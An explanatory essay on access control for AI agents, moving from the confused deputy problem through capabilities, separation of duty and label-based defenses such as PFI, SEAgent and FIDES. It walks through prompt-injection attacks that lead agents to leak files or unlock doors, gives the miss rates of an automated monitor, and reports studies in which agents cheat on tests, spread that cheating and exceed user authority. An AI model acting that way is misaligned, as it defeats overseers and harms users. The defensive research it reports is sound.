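1. Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare's staff later wanted statistics on how people used the programming language. They made the compiler record these in a file called STAT, also in SYSX, and gave it the right to write to any file in that directory.
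3. SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing information. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the debugging file.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system saw that the compiler could write in SYSX and agreed, so the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy found no easy fix within the compiler. It could reject debugging files in other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject names in SYSX, but the programmers had written this code before the directory had a name, and some users might be entitled to write there. It could reject BILL specifically, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

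Tymshare changed the operating system instead. A new system call let the compiler choose whether to open a file with its own authority or the user's. If the compiler opened the debugging file with the user's authority, the attempt to open BILL would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of authority besides file access. The rules for opening a file were already so complicated that Hardy's last written version contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

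He traced the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". The user supplied the right to write the debugging file, and Tymshare supplied the right to write in SYSX. The compiler needed both, so a static rule against holding them together would have forced Tymshare to give up either the statistics or the debugging output. The harm came from the compiler using Tymshare's right for the user's purpose. A deputy is a program that manages authority from several sources, and a confused deputy is one that someone has manipulated into misusing it.

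Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) describe the result as a gap between permission and authority. The user had no permission to write to BILL but could cause a write through a program that had that permission. An administrator who checked only the user's row of the access matrix would have missed this.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". When a Unix program opens a file, it gives only the file's name and cannot specify which right to use. The system looks for any right that would allow the access. The paper compares this to a door that opens by itself for anyone it recognises, so nobody has to choose a key.

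A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler starts with a capability for STAT, and the user hands it another for the debugging file. The compiler writes statistics with the first and debugging output with the second. It never handles a file name, so a user without a capability for BILL cannot direct debugging output to that file.

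Slides from UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy* show how to do much the same in Unix. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. If the launcher has only the user's rights, a request to open BILL fails before the compiler is involved.

Miller and colleagues point out that a program that chooses its rights explicitly can still become confused if it tries every right it holds until one works. Joining an object's name to the right to use it prevents this, because whoever names the object must also supply the right.

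This is also why capabilities are more than an access matrix stored by row. A row lists a subject's rights, but it does not determine whether the subject must choose which right to use. Miller and colleagues add that access lists usually treat a user account as the subject, while capability systems can give each running program its own rights. A user can therefore start a program with only the rights it needs for one job.

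In *ACLs Don't*, Close (2009) argued more generally that access control lists (ACLs) cannot make correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because the system loses necessary information as messages pass between them. In Hardy's story, the operating system received the compiler's request to open BILL but no information that the name came from the user.

### Revocation, confinement and ease of use

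One objection to capabilities is that once Alice gives Bob a capability for a file, she can't take it back. Miller and colleagues reply that she can instead give him a capability for a forwarder, a small object that passes his requests on to the file. To end his access, she disables the forwarder. Bob still holds his capability, but it no longer works for him or for anyone he passed it to. The technique dates from 1974.

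Another objection is that capabilities spread too easily for a system to enforce the \*-property, the rule that keeps secrets out of less secret files. In 1984, Boebert imagined a low-level user, Alice, who has a capability to write to a low-level file and stores it in that file. Bob, who has a higher clearance, may read the file, so he takes the capability and uses it to write secrets there.

The attack works only if a program that can read data can also read capabilities. Miller and colleagues note that nearly all capability systems separate the two, so Bob's right to read the file would not let him take a capability from it. For an AI agent, the harness should likewise hold passwords and access tokens outside the context window, because a token in the context is ordinary text that the model can copy wherever it can send text.

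Capabilities may also be awkward to use. Lecture slides from Purdue University include the question of how one user would share files with another. The owner can pass a capability, but then it is harder to find out who has access, which an access control list shows directly. This seems a better objection than the other two, since administrators do need to know who has access.

In 2015, Jerry Leichter objected on a cryptography mailing list that *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller and colleagues, compared improved capability systems with unimproved access lists. VMS, for example, merged several lists when it checked an access. Frantz (2015) replied that the paper used no extensions to the capability model, and that such systems dated from the 1970s. But Leichter had a point, because Tymshare's new system call improved an ordinary access system and could stop the attack on BILL. Hardy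 complained that such improvements kept multiplying.

### Attacks that capabilities do not stop

Capabilities prevent an attacker from naming a forbidden object, but the attacker may still influence what a deputy does with an object it is entitled to use. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016), in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that this limit exists even in a very small programming language. In their definition, a program is free of confused deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every protected object:

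- The attacker cannot change the object's final value.
- The attacker could have written that final value directly.

Capabilities stop the attack on BILL, but they do not stop an attack in which a web server copies a visitor's text into a protected database, because the server already holds the right to write there and the visitor supplies only the value. They also do not stop an attacker whose input determines which of two values the deputy writes.

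Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities can prevent all confused deputy attacks if the deputy never holds a right to a protected object unless the attacker holds that right too. But such a deputy would be almost useless. Their alternative tracks what influenced each value and blocks writes of attacker-influenced values to protected objects, much as Biba's integrity labels would. This rule also needs exceptions, since a customer's program should be able to affect the customer's bill.

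### Deputies on Android and in AI agents

On Android, an app that lacks a permission can get another app to use that permission on its behalf, which is called permission re-delegation. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that obtains the phone's location through the system settings app.

A natural defence is to let a deputy use only the rights that it shares with its caller:

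usable rights = R(deputy) ∩ R(caller).

Java and Microsoft's .NET have applied this idea inside programs by checking that every piece of code in the current chain of calls has the necessary permission. This check would have protected BILL, but it would also have stopped the compiler from writing to STAT, unless the compiler could mark that write as its own.

The check also misses code that has finished running but left data behind. In *Access Control Based on Execution History*, Abadi proposed computing rights from all the code that has run so far. An agent needs this broader check, because the tool that fetched a hostile page has finished by the time the agent acts on the text. But if each email the law-firm assistant opened left it with only the rights it shared with that email's author, it would soon be unable to do anything for the lawyer.

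The assistant resembles Hardy's compiler because it holds the lawyer's rights but can act on a stranger's words. Waterken, a capability software project, also compared web browsers to the compiler, since they use the user's passwords while following instructions in web pages. In a 2009 discussion of a standard for messages between websites, Close warned that copying an identifier from a response into a request creates a confused deputy. Agents often do this, for example when they write to an address found in an email.

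But the stranger in the law-firm attack names their own mailbox, whereas Hardy's user named a file that the user had no right to write. Anyone may send mail to the stranger's mailbox, so a check on the stranger's right to the destination would pass. The stranger has no right to the client's file, however. A capability system would have to carry out the stranger's request using only the stranger's rights, but the model has already read the file with the lawyer's rights, and the file and the request are in the same context window.

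### Prompt Flow Integrity

Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) tries to keep the two sources apart by dividing the agent into a trusted agent with the user's full access and an untrusted agent with little or none (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025, *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*). The trusted agent receives untrusted text only if the user approves. When a tool returns such text, PFI stores it and gives the trusted agent only a placeholder, such as #DATA0.

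Suppose a user asks for a conference date to be emailed to a colleague. The trusted agent searches the web and receives placeholders for the results. It asks the untrusted agent to extract the date, receives another placeholder, and puts that placeholder in the email. PFI replaces the placeholder with the real text when it makes the call to send the email.

Before doing so, PFI alerts the user that untrusted data is about to enter a privileged action. It also alerts the user if an answer contains untrusted data, or if the trusted agent is about to follow instructions found in such data. The user sees the text and where it came from, and can refuse.

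Kim and colleagues tested PFI with four 2024 models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as email, banking and travel, and on a set of operating-system tasks. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent in 39 to 81 percent of tasks, depending on the model. No attack succeeded against PFI on either benchmark. But the researchers counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI alerted the user, so the result holds only if users refuse every harmful request.

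PFI raised an average of 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call. Kim and colleagues report no false alarms, but they count an alert as correct whenever it involves untrusted data in a restricted use, so an alert about a harmless news summary would count as correct. A user who sees one or two alerts in every task may well start approving them without reading them.

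In the main comparison on AgentDojo, PFI completed 62 percent of tasks safely, compared with 12 percent for the ordinary agent. The ordinary agent completed 81 percent if attacks are ignored, so PFI lowered task completion by about 20 percentage points. Most of the losses the researchers examined came from models mishandling placeholders or writing poor queries for the untrusted agent, which newer models might do less often. PFI also took 63 percent longer per task and used 91 percent more tokens, the units of text a model processes.

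In the law firm's hostile trace, the trusted agent would never read the stranger's instruction, so the instruction could not make it send the file. In the honest trace, the client's address would arrive as a placeholder, and PFI would ask the lawyer before using it. If the address came from an impostor, the lawyer would see the same kind of alert and would have to notice that the address was not the client's.

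### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues begin with a stricter rule for what an agent may do. For a request q, let T(q) be the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it. Any action outside T(q) is privilege escalation, meaning that the agent has exceeded its proper authority. This rule would separate the law firm's traces exactly, but they acknowledge that T(q) is "oracle-defined" and often unknown in advance.

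Their system, SEAgent, therefore uses rules about the paths information takes. It builds a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved in a request, with an arrow wherever information passes from one to another. People, with help from a language model, label each tool with properties such as whether its data comes from outside and how much harm it could do. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered outside data to a tool that makes moderately or highly sensitive changes. SEAgent allows any action that no rule covers.

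No attacks succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. Against the unprotected agent, 39 percent of AgentDojo attacks succeeded. On a different benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent's false-alarm rate was zero on tasks with one or two tools and about 5 percent on longer ones. These results do not show how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks the same rules would block. With SEAgent's memory component switched on, average accuracy on API-Bank was 68 percent, compared with 73 percent for the unprotected agent.

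SEAgent also covers a deputy that takes orders from another agent. In one demonstration, a search agent from an unverified source asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent cannot operate the lock itself, but the lock agent can, and without SEAgent it opens the door. SEAgent blocks this path because it begins with an unverified agent. The demonstration was a single case study, and the larger test of multi-agent work ran without the security rules, so it gives little evidence of how often the rules would obstruct such work.

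At the law firm, SEAgent's basic rules would probably block both traces, because each contains a path from sensitive client data to outgoing email and a second rule prohibits such paths. The firm could add a rule about the recipient's address or have SEAgent ask the lawyer, but the graph alone does not record which email the lawyer wanted.

### AC4A

AC4A is designed to enforce narrow permissions that someone else has chosen. In Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, each permission pairs an action with part of an application's data, such as reading calendar entries for June 2026. When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs from its arguments. AC4A subtracts the permissions already granted and allows the call only if nothing remains:

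needed − granted = ∅.

An agent with permission only to read June's entries can't read July's entries or add a meeting in June. When an agent uses web pages, AC4A hides the parts of the page that the agent isn't allowed to read or use.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking. The booking agent could search for flights but needed separate permissions to book a particular flight and to read the credit card. These case studies show that the checks work as intended, but Sharma and Grossman did not run an attack benchmark or measure how often users would have to intervene. They consider the system's main practical limitation to be that someone must write and maintain the functions that map calls to permissions, since a mistake there can let an agent do too much.

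AC4A's permissions also last until someone removes them. A user might grant permission to change one event on a certain day, and the agent could later use it to delete another event on the same day. In the terms of Miller and colleagues, this authority is still ambient because the agent does not choose which permission a call uses, although the authority is much narrower than a full login. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that expire after one use, which would tie a right more closely to the request that needed it.

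### Who decides which rights a task needs

The law firm could grant rights separately for each request. For the honest trace, it could give the assistant a function that sends this file to this client at the address in the firm's records, so the model would not supply an address.

| | Hostile trace | Honest trace |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer's request | Summarise the file and check the inbox for news | Send the client a copy of the file |
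| Rights granted | Read this file, read the inbox | Read this file, read the inbox, send this file to this client |
| Call 3 | Fails, because the assistant has no right to send email | Succeeds, if the client's address is in the firm's records |

Like a declassification, this right covers only the unchanged file. A stranger's email therefore cannot alter what the client receives, which prevents the kind of attack that Rajani and colleagues describe.

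Someone still has to turn the lawyer's words into this list of rights. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a browser agent asked to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is done. The agent needs only the rights to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the required rights change, but the agent's context may now contain hostile text. Starting again with an empty context is safe but discards useful information.

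A language model could choose the rights, although hostile text might influence it too. Conseca, a system that Sharma and Grossman describe, reduces this risk by giving only trusted information, such as the user's request, to the model that writes the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy. The model could still misinterpret the request. It also couldn't get the client's new address from an email it isn't allowed to read.

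The original problem returns if the agent reads the address from the email. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this with CaMeL, a system that plans an agent's tool calls before the agent reads outside data. A homeowner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the house, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message that gave a different ID. The agent followed the correct plan and let the attacker in. The homeowner had authorised the action but had told the agent to identify the person from a message that an attacker could alter.

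Some requests don't name the recipients in advance. If the lawyer asks the assistant to answer everyone who has written about a hearing, the assistant has to read the inbox to find out who they are. The firm could let the assistant write to anyone, but that restores the broad authority that capabilities were meant to remove. The firm could instead have the lawyer approve each new recipient, or let the assistant reply to strangers only in sessions where it hasn't read any client's file. Capabilities can enforce any of these policies, but the firm has to choose among them.

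## Separation of duty between people, programs and agents

Separation of duty requires that no one party can complete a sensitive act alone. For example, if a lawyer must approve each new recipient, the law firm's assistant can prepare an email to someone new but cannot send it alone. Kirin and the Chinese Wall prevent a dangerous combination by blocking part of it, whereas separation of duty allows the whole act if enough different parties take part.

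Banks and armies have long used this "two-man rule". Li, Tripunitara and Bizri's *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* traces its first appearance in computer security to Saltzer and Schroeder, who called it separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with observing that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open it.

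### Clark and Wilson's commercial model

Bell-LaPadula protects secrets, but a company may worry more about false records and theft by its own staff. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected the integrity of commercial data. They proposed a policy based on well-formed transactions, separation of duty and an audit trail, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The workshop was held that October in response to Clark and Wilson.

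A well-formed transaction changes data only through an approved procedure that keeps the records consistent with one another. For example, a payment procedure might reduce the cash account and the debt to the supplier by the same amount. A clerk can run the procedure but can't edit either figure directly.

Books that balance can still record a payment for goods that never arrived. Clark and Wilson pointed out that "computers do not normally have direct sensors to monitor the real world", so they relied on people to check that the records match what happened. If different employees order the goods, check the delivery and authorise the payment, a false purchase gets through only if several of them lie or make mistakes.

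Someone also has to certify that each procedure does what it should, and the model forbids that person from running it. Otherwise, a programmer could certify a payment procedure that skips the invoice check whenever the supplier's name is blank, and then pay themselves by leaving the name blank. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, found that the model did not record who had certified each procedure, so the security administrator had to remember and enforce the rule by hand.

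A coding agent easily breaks separation of duty, because it can write a script, decide that it works and run it within minutes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends dividing these tasks. In its example, a developer asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent may test and propose a fix, but it may not merge it into the shared code. If hostile text in the project leads the agent to disable a security test, the proposed change must still satisfy the project's own rules before it can affect customers.

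### A purchase that needs three people

Li and colleagues take their main example from Clark and Wilson. A purchase has four steps:

1. Order the goods and record the order.
2. Record the invoice and check it against the order.
3. Check that the goods have arrived and match the invoice.
4. Authorise the payment.

Requiring a different person for every step may be too strict. Li and colleagues instead require at least three people for the whole purchase, and different people for steps 1 and 4.

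Let P be the set of permissions that a task needs, R(u) the permissions that person u holds, and k the minimum number of people. The policy holds if, for every group of k − 1 people,

R(u₁) ∪ … ∪ R(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of P.

Most companies grant permissions through roles, an arrangement known as role-based access control. A person who joins a role gets all its permissions.

| Role | Permission | Members |
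|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Order goods | Carl |
| Quality | Order goods | Bob |
| Accounting | Check the invoice | Bob |
| Warehouse | Check the goods | Alice |
| Finance | Authorise payment | Alice |

Although nobody here can both order and pay, Bob can order the goods and handle the invoice, and Alice can then confirm the delivery and pay. Two people can complete the purchase, so the company breaks the three-person requirement even though nobody holds more than two of the four permissions.

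### Role constraints and how hard they are to verify

Companies usually enforce such a policy indirectly, by limiting which roles one person may have. A role constraint is a pair (S, n), where S is a set of roles and n is a number that no one may reach. Under a static constraint, every person u must satisfy

|roles(u) ∩ S| < n.

Three constraints enforce the purchasing policy:

- ({Warehouse, Accounting, Finance}, 2)
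- ({Engineering, Finance}, 2)
- ({Quality, Finance}, 2)

The first constraint requires three different people to check the goods, check the invoice and pay. Alice breaks it because she works in both Warehouse and Finance. The other two constraints keep ordering separate from payment.

If the administrator forgets the third constraint, the system will allow a person to belong to both Quality and Finance, and that person can order goods and pay for them. Checking whether the constraints achieve the policy is much harder than checking whether everyone obeys them.

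Li and colleagues proved that this second problem is coNP-complete, even if each constraint bars just one pair of roles and the policy requires only that no single person may complete the task. A counterexample is an assignment of people to roles that obeys every constraint but still breaks the policy. Because the problem is coNP-complete, anyone can quickly check a given counterexample, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every large case.

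The proof turns a logic problem known to be hard into a question about roles. Each true-or-false variable becomes a role that a person either has or lacks. Each condition that at least one of three variables must be true becomes a permission that any of the three matching roles grants. Each condition that two variables can't both be true becomes a pair of mutually exclusive roles. Anyone who can tell whether one person could gather all the permissions can also solve the logic problem.

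An administrator can instead skip the constraints and check the policy directly against the current staff. This is also coNP-complete in general, but the work grows exponentially only with k. For a two-person policy, the administrator only has to check whether any one person holds every permission. Programs that solve logic problems also handle many large cases well in practice. However, real systems may not always be easy cases. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a newer access control model and found that realistic examples of mutually exclusive attributes brought their algorithm close to its worst case.

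### Dynamic constraints and the Agents Rule of Two

A dynamic constraint is also a pair (S, n), but it counts only the roles a person has active in one session. Under the dynamic constraint ({Engineering, Finance}, 2), an employee may belong to both roles but may not use both in the same session. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) included only static and dynamic constraints.

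The standard calls the second kind dynamic separation of duty. Li and colleagues object that it does not separate duties, because the employee can order goods in one session, log out, and pay for them in another. They think it serves least privilege instead, by limiting what can go wrong within any one session.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two has the same form, with properties in place of roles. It can be written as ({A, B, C}, 3) and is checked for each session. The same objection applies, since a user can collect private data in one session and send it out in another. But Meta's rule is meant to stop hostile text, not dishonest users, and splitting the work between sessions does protect against hostile text if nothing carries over.

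The rule's exception for supervised sessions is closer to true separation of duty, because the agent and the approver must both take part.

### Rules that follow each order

Static constraints can also fail when a person's rights change over time. Li and colleagues describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses the right to order and then gains the right to authorise payments. He never holds both rights at once, but he can now authorise payment for his own order.

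The system can prevent this by keeping a history for each order. Sandhu introduced a notation for such histories, called transaction control expressions, which Simon and Zurko summarise. Each order carries a list of steps and the role that may perform each one. When someone performs a step, their name replaces the role, so "order: Engineering; pay: Finance" becomes "order: Bob; pay: Finance". The list becomes a record of who did what, and the system refuses anyone whose name is already on it. Bob can pay for other people's orders but not his own. A step can also require several approvals, with some people's votes counting for more.

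Simon and Zurko compare this with other kinds of separation. Suppose a purchase has only two steps, creating an order and approving it, and the company wants Ana to do both jobs where the rules allow it.

| Kind of separation | Can Ana approve someone else's order? | Can she approve her own? | Can she correct her own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: nobody may belong to both roles | No, if she creates orders | No | Yes |
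| Simple dynamic: nobody may use both roles at once | Yes, after switching roles | Yes, after switching roles | Yes |
| Object-based: nobody may act on the same order twice | Yes | No | No |
| History-based: nobody may perform every step on the same order | Yes | No | Yes |

History-based separation fits Ana's job best. It needs a three-dimensional record of which person has performed which action on which object. Simon and Zurko describe this as a generalisation of the Chinese Wall's matrix, which records only which analyst has accessed which object. They consider static separation too rigid for most organisations, where people often have legitimate reasons to act in two roles.

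The history-based rule is weaker for longer tasks. In the four-step purchase, it would let one person order the goods, check the delivery and authorise payment, as long as someone else handled the invoice. The company would still need a separate rule to stop the same person from both ordering goods and authorising payment.

### A person as the second party

Separation of duty assumes that the second party makes a real decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) tested this assumption for people who supervise a coding agent. Claude Code traditionally asked its user to approve commands one by one. In auto mode, a language model decides whether to allow them.

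Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Anthropic then compared their decisions with auto mode's on the same commands.

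| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6 percent of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89 percent. If each command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

Testers and auto mode also made overlapping errors. Testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed. The second figure is based on just six refusals, but it suggests that people also found it harder to recognise the commands that auto mode missed. A second party adds less protection when it tends to miss the same things as the first.

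The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are, because the testers had no project of their own to protect. A developer whose work was at risk might read the prompts more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the report, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming commands but points out that auto mode still missed 11 percent.

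Fatigue probably explains part of the low refusal rate. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But 62 percent of users have either run the agent in a mode that skips the prompts or told it to stop asking about shell commands, which removes the second party.

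People behave differently when Claude Code shows them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39 percent of plans. Many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous, but the rejections show that users do engage with some requests for approval. A person is likely to be more useful as the second party for a few important decisions than for hundreds of small ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

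OpenAI's guide suggests choosing those decisions by identifying an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision. Suppose an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a new contract. The agent should be able to pay routine invoices on its own but need approval for the contract. Approval can't undo earlier steps, though. An agent that has to ask before it sends a message may already have read private data that could leak by another route.

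### An automated check as the second party

An automated check does not get tired, but hostile text might mislead it along with the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check designed to avoid this. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' output, so an instruction hidden in a web page never reaches it. It also doesn't receive the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

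When Anthropic included the tool results and the agent's explanations instead of hiding them, the check did worse on a test of actions that went beyond what users had authorised.

For the law firm, such a check would receive the lawyer's request and the assistant's calls but none of the emails. In the hostile trace, these would be a request for a summary followed by an attempt to send the file to an outside address, which would be good reason to block the email. In the honest trace, they would show that the lawyer wanted the file to go to the client, but not whether the address came from the client or from an impostor. Anthropic accepts a similar gap in Claude Code, where the check can't determine whether an agent looked up a job number or invented it. The firm could fill the gap with ordinary code that compares the address with its records.

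Anthropic tested the check on three sets of actions. It blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees. It missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

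The check can also lack information it needs. Willison imagines a malicious software package with instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks like routine preparation, but the program it fetches steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

The second party can also be a set of fixed rules. Jing (2026) put a policy gate and a separate executor between an agent and the operating system in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, which cut the attack success rate from 98.3 to 7.7 percent.

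### Copies of one model as reviewers

Separation of duty deters fraud among people because a dishonest employee has to find an accomplice, and either of them might get caught or report the other. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for some operations at random, so that two conspirators would work together only by chance. Simon and Zurko describe a commercial security device that used a related method. Each day, a manager chose one or two officers from each of two separate groups, and every transaction needed approval from both groups.

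Random selection achieves little if every candidate is a copy of the same language model. Copies don't need to conspire in order to fail together. The probability that a harmful act gets past two parties is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed).

If a certain kind of hostile email misleads an agent 10 percent of the time, two agents that fail independently will both be misled 1 percent of the time. If the two are copies that always fail on the same emails, both will be misled 10 percent of the time, so the second adds no protection. The rate for real copies is probably somewhere in between. Anthropic's check reads different text from the agent, which reduces the overlap in their failures, but it also runs on a Claude model, so it may share some of the agent's misjudgements.

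In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test, so an honest agent had to fail the test or report it. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. In teams that shared a record of one another's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent when the record contained only honest work.

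In one experiment, a reviewer running the same model as the workers approved only 1 of 172 cheats. A copy of a model can therefore judge another copy's work well, at least when it has a separate job and the violation is visible in the code. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared record, and the method spread to other workers. Of the 172 workers who saw them, 59 (34 percent) cheated too, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone in another experiment.

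This suggests hiding rejected work from the other agents, although Vaid has not yet tested that remedy. An honest agent's warning about the faulty test also had much less effect if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. After the warning, 82 percent of agents still cheated in that case, compared with 20 percent when the record had not labelled the cheat. A reviewer should therefore object before the system accepts the work.

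Using a different model as the reviewer might reduce shared errors. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so a company can't assume that one developer's models are always the safer reviewers. Cheating may also spread less readily in ordinary work than in Vaid's tasks, because no honest solution could pass the faulty test and the researchers planted the first cheat in most experiments.

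Agents can also fail as second parties without copying anything, if each leaves the checking to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because treating just 27 of 100 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445. The agents had to decide how much safety to sacrifice to reduce the cost.

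With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. They accounted for much less of the difference in a second task, recommending news articles.

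Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document stating what the system had to do to be safe, and to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program. All the models came from Anthropic, so the remedy may work differently with other companies' models.

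The result shows that dividing work among agents is not enough to create separation of duty. In the purchase, one employee checks that the goods arrived. The original agent teams divided the program into parts, but no agent had the job of checking the whole. The remedy gave that job to a safety lead, but also let the lead change any file. An agent with this much authority could do a lot of damage if hostile text misled it. A design closer to Clark and Wilson's model would let the lead test and reject the finished program but leave the changes to the other programmers. Srinivasan and colleagues do not report testing that arrangement.

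## Whether security labels can follow text through a language model

People who approve an agent's actions get tired, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the agent. Ordinary code has neither weakness, but it needs something definite to check, which security labels could provide. If the law firm's data had the right labels, code could let the agent send a client's file only to that client, whereas a ban on combining tools would have to remove or restrict a whole tool. But the label rule works only if every label is correct. A language model turns many labelled pieces of text into new text with no label, and researchers disagree about how precisely anyone can label it.

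### Why everything in the context gets one label

An analyst can read an ordinary program's code to find out which inputs reach which outputs. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, point out that no code describes what happens inside a language model. A sentence in one email may change how the model uses another email or have no effect, and the output doesn't reliably show which happened.

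The safe default is to treat the model's output as ADEPT treated new files, and give it the join of all the labels in the context window. If the input labels are right, this rule can't miss an influence, because the join includes the label of everything that shaped the output. But it restricts even text that the sensitive items didn't influence. Researchers call the build-up of such restrictions label creep.

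The default assumption that every input affects the output is usually right for a single model call. Xu and colleagues studied calls in open-source programs that insert data into a prompt, and found that only 12 to 14 percent of the inserted items had no visible effect on the output. But an agent's context grows over dozens of steps, and a late tool call may depend on very little of it.

### How FIDES keeps restrictive data out of the context

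Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* argues for labelling everything an agent takes in, because an attacker can use prompt injection to make the agent do anything its user could. Microsoft researchers built FIDES on this principle. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) accept the safe default and try to keep data with restrictive labels out of the context.

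A FIDES label states whether data is trusted and who may read it. Reader lists combine by intersection, as in Kravchenko and colleagues' rule. The system handles a tool's output in these steps:

1. The tool returns its data with labels, which can differ between fields. An email's date might be trusted while its body is not.
2. FIDES checks whether adding a field would make the context's label more restrictive. If so, it stores the field in a variable and gives the model only a name, such as #read_emails_0.
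3. The model can use the name like one of PFI's placeholders, by passing it to another tool or to a quarantined model that has no tools. The hidden content keeps its own label, and the quarantined model's answer goes into another variable.
4. The main model can also open a variable and read it. The context then takes on that variable's label.

The main model can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a list. FIDES records this restriction in the label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but block free text. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if any recent email requests one. If one does, the main model receives only the answer "yes". It then has the quarantined model put the meeting details in a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. A hostile email could still cause a false "yes"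 or a meeting with the wrong guests, but the main model never receives an instruction to do something else.

Two policies then decide whether a tool call may go ahead:

- **Trusted action:** the model must have chosen the call in a trusted context. The policy can also require certain arguments, such as an email's recipient, to be trusted.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who will receive the data must be on its list of readers.

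A developer can require both policies or, for outgoing data, accept either one. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for AI agents, explains that the second option lets data go to someone who isn't on the reader list, but only if no attacker could have influenced the decision to send it. This is called robust declassification.

The law firm could list the lawyer and the client's known address as the readers of the client's file, mark the file as trusted, and allow outgoing email that meets either policy. In this example, as in Costa and colleagues' tests, FIDES hides only untrusted data.

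| | Hostile trace | Honest trace |
|---|---|---|
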